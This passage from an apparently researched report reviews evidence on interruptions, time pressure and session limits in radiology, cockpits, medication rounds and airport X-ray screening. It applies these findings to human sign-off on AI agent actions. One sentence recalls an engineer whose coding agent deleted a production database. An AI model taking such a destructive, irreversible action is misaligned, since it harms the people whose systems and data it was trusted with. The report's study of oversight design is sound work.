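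Other studies of speed are less alarming. Whitaker and Cox's *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy* describes an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read 90 images at three speeds. Nearly all coped with half their usual time, and false alarms fell, but the radiologists said they couldn't keep up that pace. Whitaker and Cox themselves split 21 student radiographers into three groups, which had 15 seconds, 30 seconds or unlimited time for each of 30 X-rays, mostly of limbs. Accuracy was 83% in the fastest group and 75% in the group without a limit, but the difference was not significant and, with seven students per group, could be chance. Fifteen seconds may also be enough time to read a limb X-ray.

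AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* says that CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average, while comparable reports took 25.0. This is weak evidence about deadlines, because radiologists who set their own pace can spend more time on harder scans. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin criticise researchers for generalising from a few radiologists reading a few scans. That criticism also applies to the double-speed experiment, but misses there increased by a large amount, among skilled people doing a task where time plausibly matters.

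### An interruption before a fixed deadline

Williams and Drew suspect that their students avoided errors by taking longer. If so, the errors should appear when people can't take extra time, and Williams and Drew point out that radiologists rarely have unlimited time.

Their averages give a rough estimate of the loss. If a rule ended every search after 183 seconds, the average for an uninterrupted scan, and the clock kept running during the arithmetic, the student would lose 38 seconds to the arithmetic and 14 to repeated searching. That would leave 131 seconds of useful search, 28% less than without the interruption. If the clock stopped during the arithmetic, she would lose only the 14 seconds, or 8%. Most of the loss under a running clock would therefore come from the time away, which software could prevent by pausing the deadline.

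The number of errors that would follow is uncertain. In the double-speed experiment, halving the reading time raised the rate of major misses by about 17 percentage points. If misses rose in proportion to lost time, a 28% loss would add nine or ten points and an 8% loss fewer than three. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from radiologists reading abdominal scans to students examining lungs, and because a reader probably finds less in the last seconds of a search than in the first.

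Wynn's results also cast doubt on the argument's assumption that people recover fully when they have time. The radiologists in her study took two seconds longer and still missed more of the subtle cases. Either they didn't realise how much they had lost, or extra time would not have restored it.

Drew and colleagues' 45-minute limit for their list of cases did not test the argument, because a radiologist could spend longer on an interrupted case and hurry through one of the seven routine cases, which the researchers did not analyse. The limit was also apparently loose, since sessions lasted about 50 minutes and ended only when the radiologist had read everything.

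Monteiro and colleagues varied both interruptions and time pressure, using written cases instead of scans. They asked 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to diagnose 20 cases, told each to work either fast or slowly, and interrupted them during some of the cases. The fast group took 55 seconds per case and the slow group took 73. Interruptions added about 8 seconds, but neither interruptions nor time pressure affected accuracy.

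*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) put doctors under more pressure. In its third experiment, 30 emergency medicine residents saw progress bars and messages telling them that they were behind schedule, whatever their actual speed. This seems to have made them work faster, because they spent about 90 seconds per case, while internal medicine residents had spent about ten minutes on the same cases in the second experiment. Half of the 30 also had to answer questions from colleagues partway through each case. The interrupted residents' diagnoses were at least partly right in 42% of cases, compared with 37% for the uninterrupted residents, and the difference was not significant.

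These results are weak evidence against the idea that the two pressures combine. Both teams urged people to hurry without enforcing a time limit, and the interrupted doctors took longer in both experiments, though not significantly so with Alajaji's progress bars. Alajaji and colleagues don't say whether their times exclude the interrupting questions. The task also matters. In the second experiment, the residents could not return to the patient's history after an interruption, yet their accuracy held up. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that the residents had already formed a tentative diagnosis from the history. A single diagnosis is easier to remember than which parts of a lung one has searched. A reviewer interrupted during a short request may therefore cope as well as the residents did, but one halfway through a long plan has more to keep track of.

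Testing the argument properly would require four groups of radiologists, who read scans with or without interruptions and with or without a time cut-off enforced by the software. If interruptions caused more extra misses with the cut-off than without it, the combination would be causing harm beyond the separate effects of each. Drew's, Wynn's and Yoon's teams each varied only interruptions, and the double-speed experiment varied only time.

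## From the sterile flight deck rule to hospital medication checks

Since 1981, US aviation law has limited what airline crews may do during the riskiest parts of a flight. Hospitals borrowed the idea to protect nurses from interruptions while they check and give medicines, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials.

### The rule on the flight deck

In 1974, Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 crashed several miles short of the runway at Charlotte, North Carolina, during an instrument approach in dense fog. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilots' own idle conversation during the approach had distracted them and that they had lost track of their altitude.

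After reviewing several accidents of this kind, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the sterile flight deck rule, also called the sterile cockpit rule. It applies in "critical phases of flight", defined as taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise. During these phases, an airline may not require its crew to do anything that isn't needed to operate the aircraft safely, such as ordering galley supplies, confirming passengers' connections or filling in payroll records, and crew members may not do such things on their own initiative. The captain may not allow any activity that could distract the crew, such as eating, casual conversation or reading unrelated material. The rule covers scheduled airlines and commercial operators but not private flying.

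The evidence that the rule works comes mainly from accident investigations. Cockpit voice recorders let investigators hear what a crew talked about before a crash. But to estimate how much the talk raised the risk, they would also need to know how often other crews chat below 10,000 feet and land safely. A fall in accidents after 1981 wouldn't show that the rule worked, because flying became safer for many other reasons. Crews still break the rule. Investigators found irrelevant conversation in the cockpit before the crashes of Comair Flight 5191 in 2006 and Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009.

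The rule can also block messages that pilots need. In July 1995, a passenger door came off an ATR airliner at 600 feet, just after take-off. The flight attendant beside it had heard the door leaking air but did not think of calling the pilots, because the flight deck was sterile. She later said she would have called about a fire or a problem passenger. The FAA had warned in 1988 that this kind of hesitation could be more dangerous than the needless distractions the rule was meant to prevent. Japan Airlines responded to the problem by listing events that justify a call during take-off and landing, including smoke, abnormal noises and fuel leaks, and told attendants to call even if they weren't sure.

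### Vests, signs and quiet zones

Before giving a medicine, a nurse compares the order, the label and the patient's wristband, and she can withhold the dose if they disagree. This check resembles sign-off because she is often the last person who can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. But she also prepares and gives the medicine, so she can make mistakes that a reviewer who only approves or refuses cannot.

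Hospital versions of the sterile flight deck include vests or sashes that read "do not disturb", warning signs, and marked zones where nobody may speak to a nurse preparing medicines. Some hospitals also assign colleagues to take phone calls during medication rounds. McMullan, Raban and Westbrook (2021) reviewed 28 studies of such measures in *Reducing interruptions during medication prescribing, preparation and administration*. Twelve of the studies used vests or sashes, and five used marked quiet zones. The overall rate of interruptions fell in 21 of the 22 studies that measured it. Five of the seven studies that tested statistically for a change in errors found a significant reduction.

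These results are weaker than they look. Twenty-four of the 28 studies compared a ward before and after the change with no control group, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the improvement. In most of them, the observers were nurses from the same hospital, who may have wanted the measure to succeed. In a Dutch study by Verweij and colleagues, for example, interruptions fell by 75% and errors by 66% after nurses began wearing printed tabards on their rounds. The most common errors were failures to identify the patient, wrong times and faulty record-keeping, all of which nurses can easily correct when they know somebody is watching.

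A vest is also a much weaker measure than the aviation rule. The FAA forbids airlines to give pilots other duties, whereas a nurse wearing a vest keeps all her other responsibilities and relies on passers-by to leave her alone. Medication rounds also last longer than critical phases of flight. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses*, observed 11 nurses on two South Korean wards and found that giving medicines took more time than any other kind of direct care. The nurses were interrupted every five to six minutes, though in about half of cases they continued the first task while dealing with the second. A strict ban on interruptions during medication work would make nurses unavailable to patients for a large part of the shift.

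### Errors and interruptions on Sydney wards

When hospitals argue for vests, they most often cite figures from *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010). Researchers spent 505 hours observing 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals, while the nurses gave 4,271 medicines to 720 patients. They recorded each interruption and step on a handheld computer, and later compared what the patient had received with the medication chart. They counted clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, separately from procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity.

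Nurses made a clinical error in 25.3% of medication administrations without interruptions and in 38.9% of those with three. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. In a statistical model, each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, and differences between nurses or hospitals did not explain the association.

The raw counts are less striking. Of all 4,271 administrations, 1,067 contained a clinical error. These included 507 of the 2,005 uninterrupted administrations (25.3%), which leaves 560 of the 2,266 with at least one interruption (24.7%). The excess therefore seems to lie in the minority of administrations with several interruptions, of which only about 175 had exactly three. The same subtraction for procedural failures gives a rate of 78.6% for interrupted administrations, compared with 69.6% for uninterrupted ones.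 So interrupted nurses skipped safeguards such as the identity check more often, but the patient still usually got the right medicine.

As with the residents' phone calls in radiology, even the excess at three interruptions is only an association, because nobody assigned the interruptions at random. A drug that takes ten minutes to prepare gives colleagues more time to interrupt than a tablet does, and it also has more steps that can go wrong. A very ill patient may cause more interruptions and need more complicated prescriptions. Adjusting for differences between nurses and hospitals doesn't rule out either explanation. Rafferty and Franklin wrote in a 2017 editorial, *Interruptions in medication administration*, that a direct causal link remained to be proven.

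Studies at other hospitals have not always found the association. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a study of neonatal intensive care units, found no significant link between interruptions and the severity of errors. Only 11.8% of the nurses in that study were interrupted, perhaps because people behaved better when observed, so the study had less chance of finding a link.

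The Sydney figures have a further limitation for sign-off, because they leave out errors like that of a reviewer who approves a harmful action. The researchers counted an error when the patient did not receive what the chart said. If a doctor had mistakenly ordered a dangerous dose and the nurse gave it as written, the comparison with the chart would not have shown an error.

### Planted errors in a simulated chemotherapy unit

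Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, did test whether nurses caught other people's mistakes. They built a realistic copy of a Toronto chemotherapy unit, with manikins as patients, recorded ward noise, and actors who played patients, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen nurses from the real unit performed seven tasks, both with and without interruptions. Five of the tasks were checks, and the researchers planted one error in each, such as a syringe with 5 ml too little, so the errors worked like seeded test items. The other two tasks were giving an injection by hand over six to ten minutes and programming infusion pumps.

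The researchers then redesigned the work with nine nurses. About two months later, 19 nurses did the interrupted version with the changes in place, after 30 minutes of training. The table shows how many nurses made an error on each task.

| Task | Uninterrupted (of 18) | Interrupted (of 18) | Interrupted, after redesign (of 19) | Changes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the medicine's name | 3 | 6 | 4 | Booth, fixed workflow |
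| Check the dose | 4 | 4 | 1 | Booth, fixed workflow |
| Check the volume in a syringe | 9 | 16 | 11 | Booth, fixed workflow |
| Check the volume set on a portable pump | 10 | 17 | 11 | Booth, fixed workflow |
| Check the patient's identity | 7 | 6 | 6 | Speaking aloud |
| Inject a drug at the right speed | 8 | 16 | 6 | Visual timer |
| Program infusion pumps | 0 | 7 | 1 | No-interruption zone, speaking aloud, signs |

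The booth was a transparent enclosure around the computer where nurses checked orders, with signs for passers-by about the importance of the work inside. Under the fixed workflow, nurses took medicines from the pharmacy area straight to the booth and checked each label against the electronic order and then the paper one. A prototype of the ordering software required them to complete every check and displayed which remained. For the identity check, nurses read the patient's details aloud.

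The visual timer was a coloured display that shrank as the injection time ran out, so a nurse could see how much time was left without having to remember when she had started. The researchers marked a no-interruption zone around each infusion pump, with a light that came on when a nurse stepped up to the pump. Nurses were also supposed to say aloud the volume and rate they were entering, and signs on the pump reminded them to check the settings, clamps and tubing.

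Interruptions significantly increased errors on four tasks: the two volume checks, the injection and the pump programming. Prakash and colleagues report that the redesign significantly reduced errors on the same four. The evidence for the syringe check is weaker than their p-value of 0.038 suggests, because that value matches a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that the redesign helped. The usual two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.06. The other three results are significant under either test.

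The actors interrupted nurses at the same points with and without the booth, so the experiment could not show whether a booth or a warning light keeps people away. It showed that nurses recovered better from interruptions when the changes were in place. The list of outstanding checks probably helped, much as a record of progress would help a reviewer who has lost her place in a long plan. The changes were tested together, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

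Prakash and colleagues had less success with checks that only compare names and numbers. Speaking aloud did not improve the identity check, although nurses did so 74% of the time. The researchers suspect that such routine matching breeds complacency, and they recommend automating it, for instance with barcodes, instead of asking people to be more vigilant.

Removing the interruptions entirely would also have left many errors in place, so a hospital would still need another way to catch wrong volumes. Without interruptions, half the nurses missed the underfilled syringe, and 10 of 18 missed the wrong pump volume. After the redesign, the interrupted nurses did only about as well.

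The study also exposed the nurses to far more errors than they would meet at work, which may have made them more suspicious as the session went on. Because the researchers counted only missed errors, not false alarms, the results can't show whether the redesign improved sensitivity or just made nurses readier to report a problem.

### The Adelaide trial

*Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial on eight wards of a teaching hospital in Adelaide. On four wards, nurses wore a vest when giving medicines and learned ways to divert interruptions. The researchers also informed other staff and patients, and put up reminders. The other four wards carried on as before. Observers watched 227 nurses give 4,781 medicines over eight weeks.

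At the start of the trial, nurses had 57 interruptions per 100 administrations, and 87.9% of these were unrelated to the medicine being given. The trial aimed to reduce only these unrelated interruptions. They fell from 50 to 34 per 100 administrations on the wards with vests, while McMullan and colleagues report that they rose from 51 to 53 on the control wards. After adjusting for the type of ward and how nurses gave the medicine, the researchers estimated a reduction of 15 such interruptions per 100 administrations.

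Nurses complained that the vests were hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% of those who answered the survey said they would support making the measure hospital policy. Of the 227 nurses, 88 responded, so the opinions of the rest are unknown.

The trial did not measure errors, but the Sydney figures allow a rough estimate. If each interruption causes 12.7% more clinical errors, then preventing 15 interruptions per 100 administrations, or 0.15 per administration, would reduce errors by a little under 2% (1.127^0.15 ≈ 1.018). On a ward where nurses make an error in 25 of every 100 administrations, the vests would prevent about one error in every 200 administrations. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the whole association is causal. Westbrook, Li and colleagues also advised hospitals to weigh the likely effect on errors against the cost of the vests and against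 other measures.

### The French trial

In *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) measured errors in a randomised trial. The French health authority had recommended the vests in 2011, but hospitals had not followed the advice, and no previous randomised trial of them had measured errors. They randomised 30 units in four hospitals and analysed 29, excluding one because of missing data. The trial included 178 nurses, 1,346 patients and 383 medication rounds.

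Observers first watched nurses in every unit working without vests. Nurses in the vest group then had at least two weeks to get used to wearing a blue reflective vest with a request on the back not to interrupt them, and a poster at the entrance to each unit explained the vest to visitors. The final observations began once at least 75% of a unit's nurses were wearing the vest. Senior pharmacists who did not know which group a unit belonged to compared the observers' notes with the prescriptions. They ignored doses given at the wrong time.

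| | Vest units, before | Vest units, during | Control units, before | Control units, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 1,235 | 2,653 | 1,211 | 3,373 |
| Doses with an error | 4.94% | 7.09% | 6.44% | 6.23% |
| Doses with an interruption | 13.4% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 20.8% |

Nurses wore the vest for 90% of the observed doses, yet errors were slightly more common with vests than without. The difference could easily be due to chance. Berdot and colleagues report a p-value of 0.355 from a model that adjusts for baseline differences between the units and for similarities between doses given by the same nurse. Their abstract gives 0.192, which is close to the result of simply comparing the two final percentages. About 68% of the errors in the vest units and 80% in the control units had no potential clinical impact, and none was life-threatening.

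The two groups were not well matched. The vest units began with fewer errors and far fewer interruptions, and their nurses looked after fewer patients per round. These imbalances make small differences between the groups hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, a figure from a study of barcode scanners, and the results showed no sign of an effect near that size.

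At the 7.5% error rate that the researchers expected, a trial would need roughly 800,000 observed doses in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 2% fall, and more after allowing for similarities within units. Berdot and colleagues observed about 6,000 in the main period. Their trial therefore rules out reductions as large as those in the before-and-after studies, but it does not rule out the small benefit we would expect from the Adelaide and Sydney figures.

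### Why the vests did not reduce errors

The simplest explanation for the French result is that the vests did not stop interruptions. The share of interrupted doses rose slightly in the vest units and fell slightly in the control units, but the difference between these changes was not significant. More than half of the interruptions in the vest units came from sources such as relatives, other patients, phones, noise and missing supplies, and a vest can't prevent phone calls or shortages. The vests may even have attracted attention, since 28% of the nurses who answered a survey thought that wearing one had brought them more interruptions. The French nurses also had no instructions on how to respond to interruptions, whereas the Adelaide nurses had learned strategies for this and had many more interruptions to begin with.

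Training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Johnson, Langdon and colleagues (2019) randomised eight wards in Sydney and gave the nurses on four of them a 20-minute online course on ways to handle interruptions, such as blocking them. According to McMullan and colleagues, neither interruptions nor clinical errors changed significantly compared with the other four wards. This was a feasibility trial with 806 observed medication events, so it could have missed a modest effect.

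The French counts also suggest that even a vest that prevented every interruption would have achieved little, because interruptions seem to have caused few of the errors. Across both groups and both periods, nurses made an error in 106 of 1,552 interrupted doses (6.8%) and 431 of 6,920 uninterrupted ones (6.2%). If interruptions caused the whole difference, preventing them all would have avoided errors in about 9 of the 537 affected doses. These counts have the same weakness as the Sydney ones, because the interruptions were not randomly assigned. Nurses might, for instance, have refused interruptions during the most dangerous tasks, which would hide some of the harm.

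The kind of error also matters. In the French trial's main period, the most common error was giving the wrong dosage form, such as a tablet in place of a capsule. A nurse may well make that substitution because of what the ward has in stock, and uninterrupted time wouldn't change the decision. In the Toronto simulation, by contrast, interruptions caused many errors in tasks where nurses had to keep track of elapsed time or several pump settings. The two studies are compatible if interruptions do the most harm when a person has to hold something in memory, as the laboratory experiments would predict, and if most doses on an ordinary ward don't rely much on memory.

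A third possibility is that some interruptions prevent errors, so blocking them does harm as well as good. About 12% of the interruptions in Adelaide, or about seven per 100 administrations, concerned the medicine the nurse was giving. A nurse needs to be interrupted if, for example, the doctor has just changed the dose. Hong and Lee cite earlier research in which interruptions improved nurses' accuracy by bringing them information they had asked for. The Sydney researchers, in a summary for Safety and Health Informatics in Practice (2011), also call some interruptions central to safe care. A phone call about the old state file would have helped the engineer in the first section who let his coding agent delete a production database.

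Berdot and colleagues cite a study by Palese and colleagues in which surgical patients said that red tabards discouraged them from telling nurses about urgent matters. The sterile flight deck rule had discouraged the flight attendant beside the leaking door in the same way. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* mentions hospitals that gave up vests because they feared the vests would suggest that nobody should "bother" a nurse. None of the trials counted errors that interruptions prevented, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is unlikely to explain the French result, since the vests there hardly changed the number of interruptions of any kind.

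If useful interruptions are common, an organisation does better to remove the sources of useless ones than to ban them all. Hong and Lee's data from two wards give some indication of how much this can help. One ward restricted visits by family caregivers, who accounted for 0.8% of the interruptions there that made a nurse stop or put off a task, compared with 15.3% on the other ward. The restricted ward was of a type that usually has more nurses, so its lower overall rate of interruptions may have other causes, but the restriction surely explains why relatives interrupted so rarely. Keeping relatives away also has drawbacks.

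### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 studies of different measures against medication errors, including training, barcodes and electronic records. Together, the measures reduced the odds of an error by 30% (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.97), but results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular measure. Workflow technology such as barcode scanners and automated dispensers significantly reduced the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.62). Low-cost ward-based measures, the category that includes vests, had an odds ratio of 0.57, but the confidence interval (0.29 to 1.09) included 1, meaning no effect.

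Only two of the four studies in that category tested vests or tabards. Neither of the other two tried to reduce interruptions. One gave staff feedback on excessive doses and the other rearranged the medicine cart. The French vest trial has an odds ratio of 1.15, and the Dutch tabard study has one of 0.00. The Dutch figure must be a mistake, because it would mean that errors had practically disappeared, while the study itself reported a fall of 66%. Without the Dutch study, a standard random-effects calculation on the remaining three gives an odds ratio of about 0.93, with an interval from about 0.55 to 1.58. Eze and colleagues advise hospitals not to rely on tabards alone to reduce errors.

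Their review also includes a trial of something closer to protected review time than a vest. In 2003, Greengold and colleagues randomly assigned nursing units in two US hospitals to have medicines given either by general nurses or by dedicated medication nurses who had taken a short course on safe medication use. Across both hospitals, the dedicated nurses made errors in 15.7% of cases and the general nurses in 14.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. (The meta-analysis uses an odds ratio of 1.71 for this trial, but these percentages imply about 1.06.) Results differed between the hospitals, and in the surgical units of one, the dedicated nurses made significantly fewer errors. Relieving people of other duties may therefore help in some places, though it made no measurable difference overall.

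## The 20-minute limit on airport X-ray screening

European law limits how long airport security screeners may look at X-ray images of baggage without stopping. A screener either clears each bag or sends it to be searched by hand. Like sign-off, screening is a yes-or-no decision that one person makes many times, and almost every case is harmless. But the screener sees only an image, not a proposal with a reason for approving it, so studies of screening are little help in understanding overreliance.

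### The rule and its origin

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. They can keep working during this time, and many switch to another checkpoint task, such as searching bags or helping passengers unpack. The requirement applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The same 20-minute limit applies to screening hold baggage and cargo.

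The provision limits only a screener's time on task. It does not set a minimum time for each bag or protect her from interruptions, so an airport can comply even if she has to judge ten bags a minute.

The limit still appears to be in force. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes it as current law, and the EU was still amending the regulation in 2025, when Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920 removed several airports from its lists. However, the wording of the 20-minute provision may have changed.

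Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call the limit a precaution against declining performance and say it has no clear empirical basis. The best explanation they found came from an airport security expert, who said people believe the limit derives from research on vigilance. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, report that the limit in the United States was 30 minutes. They could not establish where that figure came from, though people they asked often cited vigilance research too.

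That research began with Mackworth's 1948 study of Royal Air Force radar operators, who watched a hand move around a dial and had to notice its occasional jumps. They missed more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and short breaks restored their performance. A 20-minute limit would make sense for that task, but X-ray screening is different. An operator who looks away for a second can miss a jump for good, while a bag stays on the screen until the screener decides. Speed and colleagues point out that no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds in a meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies. A request to delete a database also stays open until someone answers it, so radar watching is a poor model for most sign-off as well.

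### An hour of screening with and without breaks

The 2020 study tested the limit in a simulation with 71 professional screeners. Buser (2023) describes the design in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Each screener took a one-hour test of 864 cabin baggage images twice, three to five weeks apart. In one session, one image in eight contained a gun, a knife or a bomb, and in the other, half did. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked the whole hour without stopping.

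Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people needed time to warm up. Breaks had no significant effect on detection or false alarms. The screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which Buser thinks may affect performance in the long run.

The screeners' readiness to clear bags changed, although their sensitivity did not decline. When one bag in eight was dangerous, they raised fewer false alarms in the second 20 minutes than in the first. The change in the share of threats they caught may also have differed between the two sessions, but that test just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Buser also describes a four-hour experiment by Ghylin and colleagues. Between the first hour and the fourth, screeners became faster, raised fewer false alarms and caught fewer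 threats, again without a loss of sensitivity.

### Why people miss rare threats

As in the baggage experiments in the first section, screeners in the simulation flagged a smaller share of both dangerous and harmless bags when threats were rarer. They had come to expect harmless bags and needed stronger evidence to flag a bag. Real bombs and guns appear in far fewer than one in eight bags, so the effect is probably larger at a checkpoint.

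The researchers had told the screeners how often to expect a threat, but the difference between the sessions developed during the first 20 minutes, as the screeners saw for themselves how common threats were. Buser concludes that instructions alone were not enough to produce this difference. If expectations come from experience, a warning that some agent commands are destructive may have little effect on a reviewer who has just approved a thousand harmless ones.

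### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports try to change that experience with threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife, as a seeded test item, into 1% to 4% of the images of real passengers' bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system displays a message that the threat was fictional, and she checks the bag again without it. If she clears the bag, a message identifies the threat she missed.

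A screener's detection rate is the share of fictional threats she catches. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose rate is too low to take extra training and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. The projections should also offset the effect of rarity, because they make threats a regular part of the job. The evidence for this comes from experiments that varied the share of dangerous bags. None of the airport studies described here tested it directly by comparing how many real weapons screeners catch with projection on and off.

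Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined whether the detection rate is a good measure. They analysed 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first calculated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. To do this, they split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability rises with the number of test items according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

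r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, 93 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, required 159 threats per screener, and 0.9 required 357.

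By the last half-year, these numbers had roughly doubled, to 189, 324 and 728. Detection rates had risen, so the scores of good and poor screeners differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled, or may have learned to recognise the pictures. In that half-year, 82% of them saw too few fictional threats to reach a reliability of 0.8, partly because more of them also worked on other systems. An airport that used such scores to choose screeners for retraining would have chosen some because of bad luck.

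If an organisation seeded 2.9% of its approval requests, the rate at this airport, a reviewer who handled 50 requests a day would take about 64 working days to see 93 test items. Those 93 items would give a reliability of 0.7 only if reviewers differed from one another as much as these screeners did in the first half-year.

To test whether the scores were valid, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The average pass rate was 79%. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing, which would correspond to a pass rate of roughly 85%. Screeners detected a larger share of fictional threats than of smuggled items, so the score overstates how many real threats they would catch, but it is useful for ranking screeners or following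 a trend.

Unrealistic images may explain part of that gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images and estimated that 34% of projections looked wrong. For instance, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners could learn to look for such oddities instead of weapons. Seeded requests for a coding agent would have the same weakness if they named a database that the company doesn't own.

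The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener could raise her score just by flagging more bags. The system in the 2025 study counted the real bags that screeners rejected, but that isn't a count of false alarms, because many of those bags were correctly rejected for containing forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers had failed to take out. Some systems avoid the problem by inserting complete images of bags, including harmless ones, so that the airport knows which of the inserted bags should be rejected.

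### Longer sessions at a working airport

The 2023 field study used projection data to test longer sessions on real passengers' bags. It ran for 18 weeks in a remote room near the checkpoint at an international airport. The national authorities allowed it on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped if security was at risk. The researchers assigned screeners at random to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 screeners in one group could work for up to 60 minutes, or stop earlier if they felt tired. The 19 in the control group kept to the usual 20 minutes.

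The longer sessions averaged 34.7 minutes, so the study is much better evidence about half an hour of screening than about a full hour. On average, screeners caught 85.5% of fictional threats in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the control group. This is weak evidence that the two schedules are equally safe, because individual screeners varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 4.6 points worse to 4.2 points better in the longer sessions.

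Within the longer sessions, detection held steady when task load (the number of images a screener judges per minute) was low or average, but fell over time when it was high. This interaction has a plus sign in the paper's text, which would mean the opposite, but the odds ratios and conclusions both show a fall. Screeners also decided faster and rejected fewer bags as time went on.

Buser and colleagues think people search less thoroughly to save effort, especially when bags come quickly. This explanation, taken from Rubinstein (2020), fits the results better than two older ones. Boredom should have reduced detection most when there were few bags to check, and running out of mental energy should have slowed screeners down.

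They also describe an earlier study that gives more support to a limit of about 20 minutes. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed projection data from sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of threats they missed more than doubled, and most of the increase came after the point at which European screeners have to stop. However, Buser's thesis reports that the same study found a fall of only two points, so the larger figure needs checking against the original.

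The screeners who could work longer reported no more distress than the control group. Fifteen of them answered a survey, and on average they said screening became difficult after 39 minutes and the best session length was 32 minutes. The researchers suggest that airports could extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes if studies elsewhere find the same results. But their screeners could stop when they were tired, and chose to end at least 129 of the 1,170 sessions. Detection might fall further if an airport required everyone to stay for 40 minutes.

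### Quiet rooms and busy checkpoints

Some airports have moved screeners to a remote room, away from the constant noise of the checkpoint and the passengers waiting impatiently for their bags. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two settings at one European airport, using 642,035 images with fictional threats that 1,482 screeners had judged over two years. Every screener had worked in both settings, so any difference in performance can't be due to one setting having more skilled screeners. The noise averaged 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room.

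Screeners missed 13.1% of the fictional threats at the checkpoint and 1.14 percentage points fewer in the remote room, a relative reduction of 8.7%. In the remote room, they spent about 0.6 seconds longer on the threats they missed but were faster on those they caught, so the paper's summary is correct that they took longer only for the missed threats. The system did not record times for harmless bags, which make up nearly all the traffic, so the effect on queues is uncertain.

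If screeners had simply traded speed for accuracy, they would also have been slower on the threats they caught. Latscha and colleagues suggest instead that people flag bags more readily when they can't see the passengers they are delaying. That would also send more harmless bags for a hand search, but the data don't include false alarms, so they can't confirm it. The rooms may also differ in lighting and other ways, so noise and impatient passengers may not explain the whole difference.

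The published models estimate the effects of setting, time on task and task load separately. The table shows the change in a typical screener's detection rate, in percentage points, calculated from the models' odds ratios. Each row shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, except the row for the change of room.

| Change | Buser and colleagues (sessions up to 60 minutes) | Latscha and colleagues (sessions up to 25 minutes) |
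|---|---|---|
| More time on task, at average load | −0.8 (not significant) | −0.3 |
| Higher load, at average time on task | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| More time on task, at high load | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| Remote room instead of checkpoint | not tested | +1.1 |
| A more skilled screener | +5.9 | +4.9 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because one standard deviation of time on task was presumably longer in the study with longer sessions. But in both studies, time on task did more harm at high load, and differences between individual screeners mattered more than anything else. Latscha and colleagues conclude that better selection and training would improve detection more than remote rooms would.

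Detection started at a higher level in the quiet remote room but fell by a similar amount during a session in both settings. This suggests that quiet surroundings and limits on time on task solve different problems, and that reviewers of automated decisions need both.

### A fixed limit and the case for caution

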